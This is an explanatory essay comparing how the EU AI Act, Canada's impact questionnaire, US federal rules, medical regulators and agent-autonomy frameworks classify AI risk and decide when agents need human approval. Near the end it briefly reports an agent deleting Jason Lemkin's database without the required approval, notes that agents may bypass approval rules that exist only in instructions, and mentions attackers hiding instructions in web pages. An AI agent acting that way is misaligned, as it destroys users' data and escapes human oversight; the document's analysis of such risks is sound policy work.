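The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI uses into four tiers by risk. The top tier is banned outright, and the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine such practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements, and the Act does not regulate the rest.

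Article 6 of the EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. A program that sets the dose in an insulin pump would qualify. The second covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment uses, for example, include software that sorts CVs but not software that tells couriers where demand will be high and leaves them free to ignore the prediction.

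Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, generally the organisation that develops the system. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a legal commentary, the provider must assess and reduce the particular product's risks, document it in detail, declare that it conforms to the law and register it in an EU database. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must inform the people affected and assign competent staff to oversee it. A company that builds an agent to sift CVs using a general-purpose model becomes a provider itself.

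The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed account of how to apply Article 6 of the EU AI Act. The Commission published them for consultation on 19 May 2026, and they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

According to the European Commission, the Annex III route starts from a system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If the provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission counts those uses as intended, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes the excluded use.

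A system stays on the EU's high-risk list even if a person approves each output, because that approval doesn't change what the system is for. The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. The US military standard and the nuclear regulators, by contrast, give some credit for a timely check. Experiments on how people review AI support the EU's refusal to give this credit automatically, but the EU also gives none for a reviewer who has proved good at catching errors.

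### Exemptions for minor tasks

A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk class if the system meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). All four cover systems that don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission's examples show that it interprets the conditions narrowly.

| Exempt task | Example that qualifies | Example that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents into fixed folders | Labelling the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
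| Improving finished human work | Polishing the wording of a manager's completed promotion report | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| A preparatory task | Showing a caseworker the law on a type of benefit | Recommending an outcome for a particular claimant |

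A system can't use any of these exemptions if it *profiles* people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting their behaviour is. The rule protects everyone the system evaluates, including staff. A tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions might qualify for the third exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

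A provider can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting a system into small modules and exempting each one. If the modules together influence decisions about individuals, the European Commission assesses them as a single system. It applies the same rule to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This is sensible because individually harmless actions can cause harm in combination.

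Providers judge for themselves whether an exemption applies, and some of the distinctions are hard to defend. The Commission exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a caseworker who is deciding on healthcare benefits. But summarising means choosing which facts to leave out, which is much like labelling them "less useful". If the tool leaves out a diagnosis and the caseworker doesn't go back to the reports, the claimant may lose the benefit. The Commission says the caseworker must review the relevant information. The exemption therefore relies on a diligent reviewer, even though adding a reviewer isn't supposed to be enough to qualify for an exemption.

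### The 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for products. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

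One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Without standards, it has to work out for itself what, for example, adequate accuracy means. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

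The Omnibus also clarifies what a safety component is. In the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI counts as one if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. Otherwise, AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety doesn't count. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) cites an example from the Commission's draft, a program that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its maker may describe it as a way to save fuel, but a failure could fill the house with carbon monoxide. The draft predates the amendment, but the program would probably still count as a safety component. Classification under the product route therefore depends partly on the harm errors could cause, which is mostly not the case under the Annex III route.

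### Canada: a score from a questionnaire

Canada's federal government scores each system instead of checking it against a list of uses. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that makes administrative decisions about a department's clients, or helps officials make them. The directive applies to simple rule-based programs as well as neural networks. A department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before putting such a system into use.

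The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions that add points for risk and 41 that add points for measures to reduce it. The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, determine the impact level. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV up to 100%.

The level determines what the department must do. Under the directive's April 2023 text, a system at Level I or II may make decisions without direct human involvement, while at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Level III systems also need approval from the department's most senior official, and Level IV systems need it from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records further amendments in June 2025, but the required human involvement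 still varies with the level.

An earlier version of the tool distinguished the levels by reversibility and duration, from "reversible and brief" for decisions with little impact to "irreversible and perpetual" for those with very high impact. The current version treats these as two factors among several, alongside the context and the risk in the data. The change is smaller than it seems, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat already calculated the level from a score. The old definition described what the score was meant to measure, but many other factors also contributed points.

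| Risk area | Earlier maximum | Share | Current maximum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 | 21% | 22 | 13% |
| System | 0 | 0% | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 6 | 5% | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 7 | 6% | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 42 | 33% | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 44 | 35% | 55 | 33% |
| **Total** | **126** | | **169** | |

Questions about data, such as whether it is personal or classified, can add more points than questions about what the decision does to people. A system with the worst possible scores for impact and type of decision, and no other points, gets 60 points out of 169 (36%), which is Level II, "moderate impact". A system with no points in those two areas and the maximum everywhere else gets 109 points (64%), which is Level III, "high impact", although it has no impact on anyone. Real systems won't be this extreme, since a system that can seriously harm people usually uses personal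 data too. But because the points are added together, safe answers in one area can offset dangerous ones in another. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, partly avoids this problem, because a fault that can't injure anyone gets no safety grade however often it occurs.

A department deducts 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of the points for risk reduction, or 62 of the 77 available. The deduction moves any system with 86 to 100 risk points from Level III to Level II, where the 2023 text lets the system decide alone. For example, a system with 100 points (59%) drops to 85 (50%). The measures that earn points for risk reduction include consultations, audit trails and privacy safeguards. These are useful, but many of them don't make a wrong decision less harmful, and a department that adopts enough of them can drop the requirement for a human decision.

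The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the questions on risk reduction, because departments get no credit for safeguards they can't confirm. But on the risk questions it rewards departments for not knowing, because a department that investigates whether a decision is reversible and finds that it isn't may score higher than if it had never looked. The US military standard instead makes engineers who skip the analysis record a higher risk.

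The Secretariat could reply that the first assessment happens early in the design, when some answers are bound to be missing. Departments must repeat it before the system goes into use, and they may have to produce evidence for their answers. This helps, but some facts, such as how long a wrong refusal affects a family, may still be unknown by then. Giving unknown answers the highest score until the facts are established would give departments a reason to look for them.

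The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage a claims workload gave it 30 risk points and Level I, the lowest level, so it needed no peer review and the department didn't have to notify the people affected. A similar tool might well be high-risk in the EU, because the Commission's examples of high-risk systems include software that prioritises applications for unemployment support.

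### US federal agencies: what a decision rests on

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which governs how federal agencies, but not private companies, use AI. The memorandum classifies AI as *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Such effects include losing access to housing, employment or essential government services. A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

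The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on applications for federal benefits. The list works differently from Annex III because an agency can rebut the presumption by documenting that a particular system doesn't meet the definition.

An agency must test a high-impact system before use, assess its likely impact, monitor the results, train the operators, provide suitable human oversight and give people a way to appeal. The budget office gave agencies a year to comply. After that, they were to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet these requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer had granted a waiver.

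The phrase "principal basis" is difficult to apply because it refers to how people use an output, which may not match the instructions. Caseworkers in one office might decide every case by a score that caseworkers in another office ignore. An agency that classifies the system from its manual alone will miss this difference.

### Medicine: influence and consequence

Medical regulators have divided "principal basis" into degrees. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a grid for software that is itself a medical device. The grid combines the patient's condition with the role the software's output plays in their care.

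| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical** | IV | III | II |
| **Serious** | III | II | I |
| **Non-serious** | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest impact. "Drives" means the output guides the next steps in care, for instance by identifying patients who need urgent attention. "Informs" means the output adds information without setting off immediate action. A program that moves X-rays of possible collapsed lungs to the front of the queue drives care in a critical situation, so it belongs in category III. If it made the diagnosis itself, it would be in category IV.

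Each step away from the decision lowers the category by one, until it reaches I. A program that only informs doctors about critical patients is therefore in the same category as one that treats a minor complaint. That seems fair if the doctors have other information and the time to use it, but the grid doesn't account for either.

The forum's grid isn't law, and the forum's members have their own classes. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation based its classes partly on reversibility. It put software that supports diagnosis or treatment in the strictest class if the resulting decisions could cause death or an irreversible decline in health, and one class lower if they could cause a serious decline or make surgery necessary.

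The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar idea to AI that produces evidence about drugs. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency defined *model risk* as a combination of model influence, which is how much the AI's output contributes compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. The FDA expects more evidence that a model is credible for its intended use when the model risk is higher.

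In one of the FDA's examples, a company is testing a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. It uses a model to predict which trial participants are at low risk and can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. If the company bases that choice on the model alone, the model's influence is high. The consequence is also high, because a mistake could leave a participant at home with a reaction that only a hospital can treat. In another example, a model checks whether a factory has filled its vials to the right level. The factory also measures a sample of vials independently, which lowers the model's influence.

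This is close to the military standard's matrix of control and severity. An analyst using that matrix judges how much control a program has, while the FDA more usefully asks what other evidence the decision rests on. Like any second check, that evidence helps less if the same thing, such as foam in a vial, can cause errors in both it and the program's output.

### One benefits tool under three schemes

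Suppose a government department builds a tool for disability-benefit claims. In its first year, the tool reads the application and the medical evidence and recommends that a caseworker approve or refuse the claim. In its second year, it decides alone, and claimants can appeal to a person. The case is realistic, since a Government of Canada catalogue lists an assessment of automation to support disability-benefit decisions.

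| Scheme | First year: recommends | Second year: decides | What settles the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | High-risk | High-risk | What the tool is for |
| Canada | Depends on the score | Same or higher, unless mitigation offsets it | Total points for the whole project |
| United States | High-impact if decisions rest on the recommendation | High-impact | How much the decision rests on the output |

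Under the EU's AI Act, the disability tool is high-risk in both years. Annex III covers tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and the Commission counts invalidity benefits among them. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit. The disability tool also evaluates people's health from personal data, so it profiles them and can't use an exemption. The second year may raise other legal problems, because EU data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone.

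In Canada, the class depends on a points score, and a few points for paperwork could determine whether a person ever looks at a claim. The scores in this example are invented, but the thresholds are real. Suppose the tool scores 80 in its first year, which is 47% and Level II. If replacing the caseworker's judgement adds 6 points, the score rises to 86, or 51%, which is Level III. Under the 2023 text, a person must then make the final decision. But with 62 points for risk reduction, a 15% deduction lowers the score to 73, or 43%, so the tool returns to Level II and may decide alone.

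In the United States, the tool is clearly high-impact in the second year, because it decides alone and is therefore a principal basis for the decision. In the first year, the agency must presume that the tool is high-impact unless it can document that caseworkers don't base their decisions on the recommendation. If they follow it 97% of the time, that doesn't prove they depend on it, since they might have reached the same answers by themselves. The agency could hide the recommendation for a random sample of claims and see whether the decisions change. If refusals fall from 40% to 30% when caseworkers can't see the recommendation, they are relying on it heavily. They may also come to rely on the tool more as they get used to it, so it could become high-impact without any change to the software.

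The schemes differ most over an even more limited version of the tool that summarises the medical reports without recommending anything. In the EU, it would probably not be classed as high-risk. In the United States, it could still be high-impact if caseworkers read only the summary. In Canada, it might score nearly as high as the version that makes recommendations, because it handles the same sensitive data in the same kind of case.

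None of the three classes depends directly on how often the tool is wrong. A version that makes one error in 10,000 claims can be in the same class as a version that makes one in ten. That is reasonable at the start, since nobody has measured the error rate, and all three governments require some testing later. But a department can't use the class to determine whether its tool is good enough to decide alone.

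### Objections to sorting by sector

Sector lists treat similar harms differently. Under the Commission's draft, software that assesses a person's credit is high-risk if the loan is for a mortgage but not if it is for a holiday. The list includes pricing life insurance but not car insurance. Cash benefits for families count as essential support, but tax relief doesn't, because it isn't a benefit as such. Yet a family that wrongly loses 2,000 euros of tax relief is worse off than one that wrongly loses 200 euros of benefit.

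One reason to list benefits decisions in Annex III of the AI Act is that people who need benefits often depend on them and are in a weak position against the authority that pays them. The list can also be corrected, because the Act provides for a yearly review and the Commission can add uses without passing a new law. These are good reasons for having a list, but they don't justify every entry on it, and a yearly review tends to come after harm has happened.

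Another objection is that a list of AI uses misses harmful software that isn't AI. The AI Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that run purely on rules written by people. If MiDAS, Michigan's program for finding benefit fraud, only applied rules that programmers had written, a copy of it in Europe might fall outside the Act. Although inferred rules may need a law of their own because they are harder to inspect, the claimants' main complaints about MiDAS were about unanswered questionnaires and averaged earnings. Neither required machine learning, so Canada's broader definition handles this case better.

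Sorting by purpose also leaves out the action set. An agent that pays a company's suppliers is in none of the eight areas, even if it can empty the company's bank account. Defenders can fairly say that the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and that companies already have a reason to protect their own money. That argument works for the company's own losses, but less well when an unpaid supplier is a one-person business, or when an agent with a browser takes actions that have little to do with its advertised purpose.

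Finally, under a sector list, a safer design does not lower a system's risk class. Suppose a provider changes a benefits tool so that it can no longer refuse claims, only approve them or pass them to a caseworker. Most of its errors will then cost the government money rather than leave a claimant without income. This improvement might count under Canada's questionnaire, but the tool stays high-risk in the EU. The Commission says explicitly that even a system that only grants benefits is high-risk, because the authority may later reclaim money it paid by mistake.

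The best argument for sorting by sector is that it is hard to manipulate. A provider usually knows more about its system than the regulator does, so it can skew its estimates of harm, reversibility or human influence to get a milder class. It can't easily pretend that a disability-benefit tool is for something else, because anyone who reads the sales material can check the class, including claimants and their lawyers. The drawback is that some fairly harmless systems must go through the full procedure. The US approach of presuming that listed uses are high-impact and letting agencies show otherwise reduces this problem, but it works only if somebody outside the agency checks the evidence.

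## How much may an AI agent do without approval?

Since 2025, several groups have written schemes specifically for AI agents. Most grade an agent's actions or deployment rather than its purpose, and try to determine which actions it may take alone, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden.

### Impact and likelihood

IMDA tells companies to assess an agent's risk by how bad the harm would be (impact) and how likely it is (likelihood). In version 1.5 of the framework, impact depends on how well the field tolerates errors, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or external systems, the scope of its actions, and whether people can reverse them. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and of the whole system, its exposure to external systems, and whether an outside company supplies or runs it.

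The scope of actions belongs under impact because it limits how much harm a mistake can do. Autonomy belongs under likelihood because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a fixed procedure. External systems appear on both lists because an agent can leak data by sending it to another company's service, which adds to the impact, and may find instructions that an attacker has hidden in web pages, which adds to the likelihood.

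The two lists overlap further in practice. An agent with more tools has more ways to pick the wrong one, and an agent that needs no approval can repeat a mistake many times before anyone stops it. IMDA also gives no weights or thresholds, so two companies could follow the framework and still rate the same agent differently.

Dayos, the automation company with the IT help-desk agent, set its own thresholds. It scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

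| Tier | Share of tickets | Rating | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Updates to the list of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

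Dayos bars the agent from Tier 3 work because it considers agents too immature for it, and it plans to reconsider once better safeguards have been shown to work. The question about oversight doesn't explain this restriction, since an engineer can review a production deployment, which puts new software into live use, about as easily as a repair to a failed connection. The tiers also overlap, because granting an access request, which is in Tier 1, changes somebody's permissions, which is in Tier 3.

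### Five criteria for a single action

Ghanem wrote his scheme for software security, where AI now writes code, defends networks and looks for flaws. He grades each action separately, because an agent that may safely attack an isolated copy of a system may still need permission to attack the live one. He uses five criteria. Two are reversibility and *consequence*, his word for severity. The others are:

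- *Time-criticality* is whether the action must happen sooner than a competent person could review it.
- *Verifiability* is whether something independent of the agent can check the result. Ordinary programs and mathematical proofs score highest. Another AI model counts only if measurements show that it doesn't share the agent's blind spots.
- *Adversarial exposure* is whether an attacker can influence the agent's inputs, or whether the action changes the models and safeguards themselves.

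A rule turns the five ratings into the highest level of autonomy that the action may have.

| Highest level | Who acts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | The machine alone | Fast automatic undo, low consequence, a good independent check and low exposure to attackers |
| L3 | The machine, within limits that a person sets beforehand and can enforce with a veto | The action is too urgent for review and is either reversible or verifiable, or it misses just one L4 condition |
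| L2 | The machine, after a person approves the action | High consequence or low reversibility, with enough time for an informed review |
| L1 | A person, with the machine's advice | No good independent check, and either high consequence or high exposure to attackers |

At L0, a person does the work unaided or with information from the machine. People always make certain decisions, such as whether to change what the system is supposed to do, widen its limits, retrain its models or switch off a safeguard.

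Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion because it limits the harm an error can do. If an agent wrongly blocks a customer's connection and the block expires after ten minutes, the customer loses ten minutes of service. Without an expiry, the customer might stay blocked until somebody investigates.

His rule gives reversibility less weight than this suggests. An urgent, verifiable action can reach L3 even if nobody can undo it, although he says elsewhere that actions within the preset limits must be reversible. The rows also overlap. A high-consequence action that meets every other L4 condition fits both L3 and L2, and a cautious organisation would choose L2. The five criteria leave out detectability, which matters because somebody has to notice that an action was wrong before undoing it. An independent check partly covers this.

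### Twelve classes of financial action

For banks, Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, ordered roughly by how hard they are to undo.

| Class | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up transactions | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Run a simulation | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft | Write a memo for a person | Full |
| A4 Recommend | Suggest how to settle a case | Full |
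| A5 Write internally | Add a case note | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partial |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard |
| A8 Make a bounded transaction | Block a card | Partial |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | None |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | None, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Deploy to production | None, and adds to other risks |
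| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | Adds to other risks |

A bank would record which classes an agent may and may not use. It would separately record the agent's operating conditions, controls and autonomy. The autonomy tiers run from T0 to T4. At T0, the agent can only read and suggest. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent does the whole task but calls for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4, it acts without approval inside limits that software enforces.

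Some argue that, if we consider only the actions a system can take, a fully autonomous agent that can only read, and so can't send money, is less risky than an assistant that drafts wire transfers for one-click approval. Suppose the assistant drafts 1,000 transfers, gets 1% of them wrong, and the person approving them misses 30% of the errors. Three wrong transfers go out, and the bank may never recover the money.

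The comparison does not account for what the agent reads. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that access to sensitive data can make a read-only agent considerably riskier, and their table does not cover leaks and theft through security flaws.

They also do not accept an approval button as proof that people review the agent's proposals. If the logs show that people approve everything reflexively, the agent belongs in T3, even if the bank has configured it for T2. To get a T2 rating, a bank would have to show how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

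Hsu and colleagues leave it to the bank and its regulators to decide how much autonomy each class deserves. US regulators have given little guidance. In April 2026, the federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on managing model risk.

### Levels of autonomy

The most widely borrowed scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), in which Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role:

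1. An *operator* directs all the agent's actions.
2. A *collaborator* plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over at any point.
3. A *consultant* gives expertise and preferences while the agent leads.
4. An *approver* steps in only when the agent fails, reaches a risky situation or meets a condition that the user has set.
5. An *observer* can read the logs and press an emergency off switch, but can't otherwise get involved.

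They give the coding agent Devin as an example of level 4 and Voyager, which plays *Minecraft*, as an example of level 5. IMDA draws on the scale, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts all five levels. But level numbers aren't comparable across schemes. A level 4 agent on this scale still asks for approval of risky actions, whereas an L4 action in Ghanem's scheme needs no approval.

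Feng and colleagues treat autonomy and *agency*, their term for what an agent can do, as separate design choices. Safin and Balta (2026) divide agency into five levels in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. At the lowest, the agent only works on text it is given. Higher levels add, in turn, local tools, read access to outside sources, the ability to make changes that are easy to reverse, and finally those that are hard to reverse, such as payments. Safin and Balta point out that reversibility does not depend on who authorises an action, so a manager's approval does not make a payment easier to take back.

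Safin and Balta argue that designers in regulated fields can't choose an agent's levels of autonomy and agency independently. People correct fewer of an agent's errors when it has more autonomy, so a more autonomous agent should have less agency. They sketch this trade-off as a set of curves but give no formula. They consider two combinations workable: a read-only agent that monitors new laws by itself, and a "supertool" that can take irreversible actions but only when a person triggers each one.

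The supertool resembles the wire-transfer assistant that worries Hsu and colleagues. Its safety depends on how well the person checks. Someone who orders a particular payment knows the right amount and recipient, but someone who approves a queue of payments that an agent has drafted may not know either.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an ExxonMobil scheme that separates what an agent can do from what it may do. Reviewers first rate the agent's capability on a five-level scale, which sets the highest permission it can get. They then consider the possible harm, reversibility and accountability, and lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the developers have to redesign the system.

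ExxonMobil gives two agents one level less autonomy than their capabilities would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this without supervision, but a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data that depends on it, so a person approves the consequential steps. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It may only advise them, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

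Keeping the scales separate is sensible, since a capable agent may still be dangerous to leave alone. Using capability as a ceiling is harder to defend, because simple systems are often the best candidates for autonomy. An agent that only recognises patterns gets the lowest permission, so a person must start each task. The F-16's collision-avoidance system, for example, would be useless if it had to wait for an unconscious pilot. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may warrant more freedom within a narrow scope, but their table of levels doesn't allow for it.

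Permission may also have to change while an agent works. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) makes permission depend on whether the evidence supporting it still applies. Suppose a trading agent passed its tests in calm markets. It gets authorisation for an order, but prices start to swing wildly while the order waits in a queue. The tests no longer support the agent's trading limit, so the scheme lowers the limit, and a gateway rejects the order because its authorisation is out of date. With fixed permissions, the order might still go through, since neither the agent nor the written policy has changed.

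### The same three actions under three schemes

A password reset, a 50-dollar customer refund and a production deployment show how far the schemes disagree. Some of these ratings extend the rules beyond their original use, since Dayos doesn't list refunds and Ghanem wrote for security work.

| Action | Dayos | Ghanem | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | Tier 1, agent acts alone | L3 with an independent identity check, L1 without | Probably A11, a change of access |
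| 50-dollar refund | Probably Tier 2, a person approves | L2, or L3 if the shop can still cancel the payment | A9, or A8 if the shop can still cancel the payment |
| Production deployment | Tier 3, agent may not act | L3 with reliable tests and automatic rollback, otherwise L2 | A11 |

The sources disagree most about deployment. Dayos won't let its agent deploy even with approval. Ghanem would let an agent deploy a security fix without approval if the fix has passed tests, goes to a small group of users first, and is rolled back automatically if something goes wrong. Dayos rates the type of ticket, whereas Ghanem rates the action together with its safeguards. Hsu and colleagues class a deployment as irreversible, record rollback separately as a control, and put deployment on the prohibited list in their worked example of a coding agent.

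Unlike Dayos's tiers, Ghanem's approach gives companies a reason to build better safeguards. But rolling back software restores only the old code. It doesn't unsend the e-mails the faulty version sent or recover the records it overwrote. A company that relies on rollback to justify autonomy should check what the software can change while it is running.

For the password reset, by contrast, Dayos is the most lenient. Its agent acts once the user confirms, but attackers sometimes pose as employees who have forgotten their passwords, and they would confirm too. Under Ghanem's rule, a reset without a good identity check drops to L1 because the attacker controls the input. Hsu and colleagues' classes would probably put the reset alongside the production deployment, which seems too strict for an ordinary account but not for an administrator's.

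Ghanem's rule looks too strict for the refund. It requires approval for any irreversible action if there is time to get it, even when the action can lose only 50 dollars. Reviewing such refunds wastes money unless the agent gets more than 5.7% of them wrong, which is the shop's break-even rate. The shop could get around the rule by holding each refund for a day while a program checks it and cancels it if it fails. Only the exposure to fraudsters would then count against the refund, and it would qualify for L3. Capping total refunds would be simpler and wouldn't make customers wait.

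### How often agents do things they can't undo

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents, using data from the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and its public interface for developers. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, only 0.8% of *tool calls* (single uses of a tool, such as reading a file or sending a message) appeared to be irreversible. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, according to the same summary.

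An irreversible share of 0.8% means that one call in 125 can't be undone. If such calls were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls during a job would have a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call. They are probably concentrated in certain jobs, so most agents would make none and a few would make many. The share also depends on how many harmless calls an agent makes. An agent that reads 200 files before it sends a payment has a lower irreversible share than one that reads ten, even though both payments are irreversible.

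A call may also be misjudged as reversible or irreversible, because its record may not show whether a backup exists. A human in the loop doesn't necessarily check anything, and these overall percentages can't show whether people reviewed the irreversible calls.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls through the public interface. Programmers keep old versions of their code, so they can reverse most edits in seconds. Finance and accounting made up only 4%, according to Cosmic. If agents take on more work there, the share of actions that can't be reversed could rise even if people use agents just as carefully.

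### Should any agent be fully autonomous?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues argue against full autonomy because, as Safin and Balta summarise it, the risks to people increase with every increase in autonomy. On this view, semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefits and risks because they keep meaningful human oversight. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position.

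The argument for requiring approval is strongest when the action set is large and would stay the same without a reviewer. A competent reviewer stops some harmful actions that would otherwise go through. If an agent can run any command, limits set in advance are likely to miss something a person would have noticed.

The argument is weaker when used to compare different agents. An autonomous agent that can only read may be safer than a supervised one that moves money, so a ban based on autonomy alone could rule out the safer one. Mitchell and colleagues can answer that supervising the read-only agent would make it safer still, but the supervision would take effort and might prevent very little harm.

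Ghanem argues that oversight in the wrong place wears down reviewers' attention and skill, and that waiting for approval during an attack helps the attacker. He cites the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, in which the US defence research agency DARPA had automated systems find and repair software flaws with no human help. They found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those. They also found 18 unknown flaws in real software, at an average cost of about $152 per task. This is good evidence that such systems are useful, but it is little evidence about the risk because a contest has no customers to harm.

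Hsu and colleagues add that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe fallback may be safer than a T3 agent that hands over to an unreliable person. Their example of a T4 agent is a program that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds. No person could approve its decisions in time, and few people would want banks to stop using it.

By their definition, full autonomy is already in use, but only within preset rules. Ghanem would also have people at every level decide what the system should do, answer for the results and be able to stop it. He and Mitchell's group could probably agree to reject an agent that nobody can stop. They are more likely to disagree about agents that act without approval within limits a person has set and can enforce.

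For those agents, how much they may do without approval should depend on the size of the action set. Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion seems right for an agent that can move money, change permissions and run any command, because nobody can yet show that its error rate is low enough. But it seems too broad for an agent that searches for flaws in an isolated copy of a program. Semi-autonomy also requires enforcement. An agent wiped Jason Lemkin's database without asking first, although it was supposed to. IMDA recommends building approval steps into the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a requirement that exists only in its instructions.

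### Which schemes have evidence behind them?

Dayos and ExxonMobil use their schemes on working systems, but neither has published error rates. Dayos reports that it replaced its old ticketing software in 45 days and saves 121,000 dollars a year in licence fees. These figures don't measure how many resets were wrong. Zheng and colleagues say their two agents show that the framework manages risk effectively, yet they leave its evaluation to future work. IMDA revised its framework after feedback from more than 60 companies, which probably made it more practical but didn't test whether the factors predict harm.

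Shajari ran controlled tests with a simulated broker, in which the gateway rejected out-of-date orders as intended. The tests cover the mechanism in one field and can't show whether the limits the gateway enforces are the right ones. Safin and Balta give two worked examples from the public sector. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, propose levels of independence that a company may grant only after showing that its systems can enforce the agent's limits, and illustrate the method with a fictional bank.

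Ghanem labels his main claims as hypotheses and says what would refute them. One hypothesis is that an AI reviewer built from the same model as the agent misses the agent's errors more often than other errors. Experiments with several AI-written programs support a similar claim, but nobody has tested the hypothesis across writing, defending and attacking software together.

Hsu and colleagues' scheme is a working draft with a testing plan. They would first find out whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. If they don't, one bank's T2 agent could be another's T3, and the ratings would be useless for comparison. Banks would then test their own agents, looking for controls that exist only in documents and permissions that are broader than the policy. The plan allows for stopping if the profiles cost too much or don't help anyone decide.

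Dayos could run a simpler test with its Tier 1 audit records. If it published how many of the audited actions were wrong, and how many of those it completely reversed, others could judge whether "fully reversible" is accurate.

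## What happened where systems act alone in high-stakes work?

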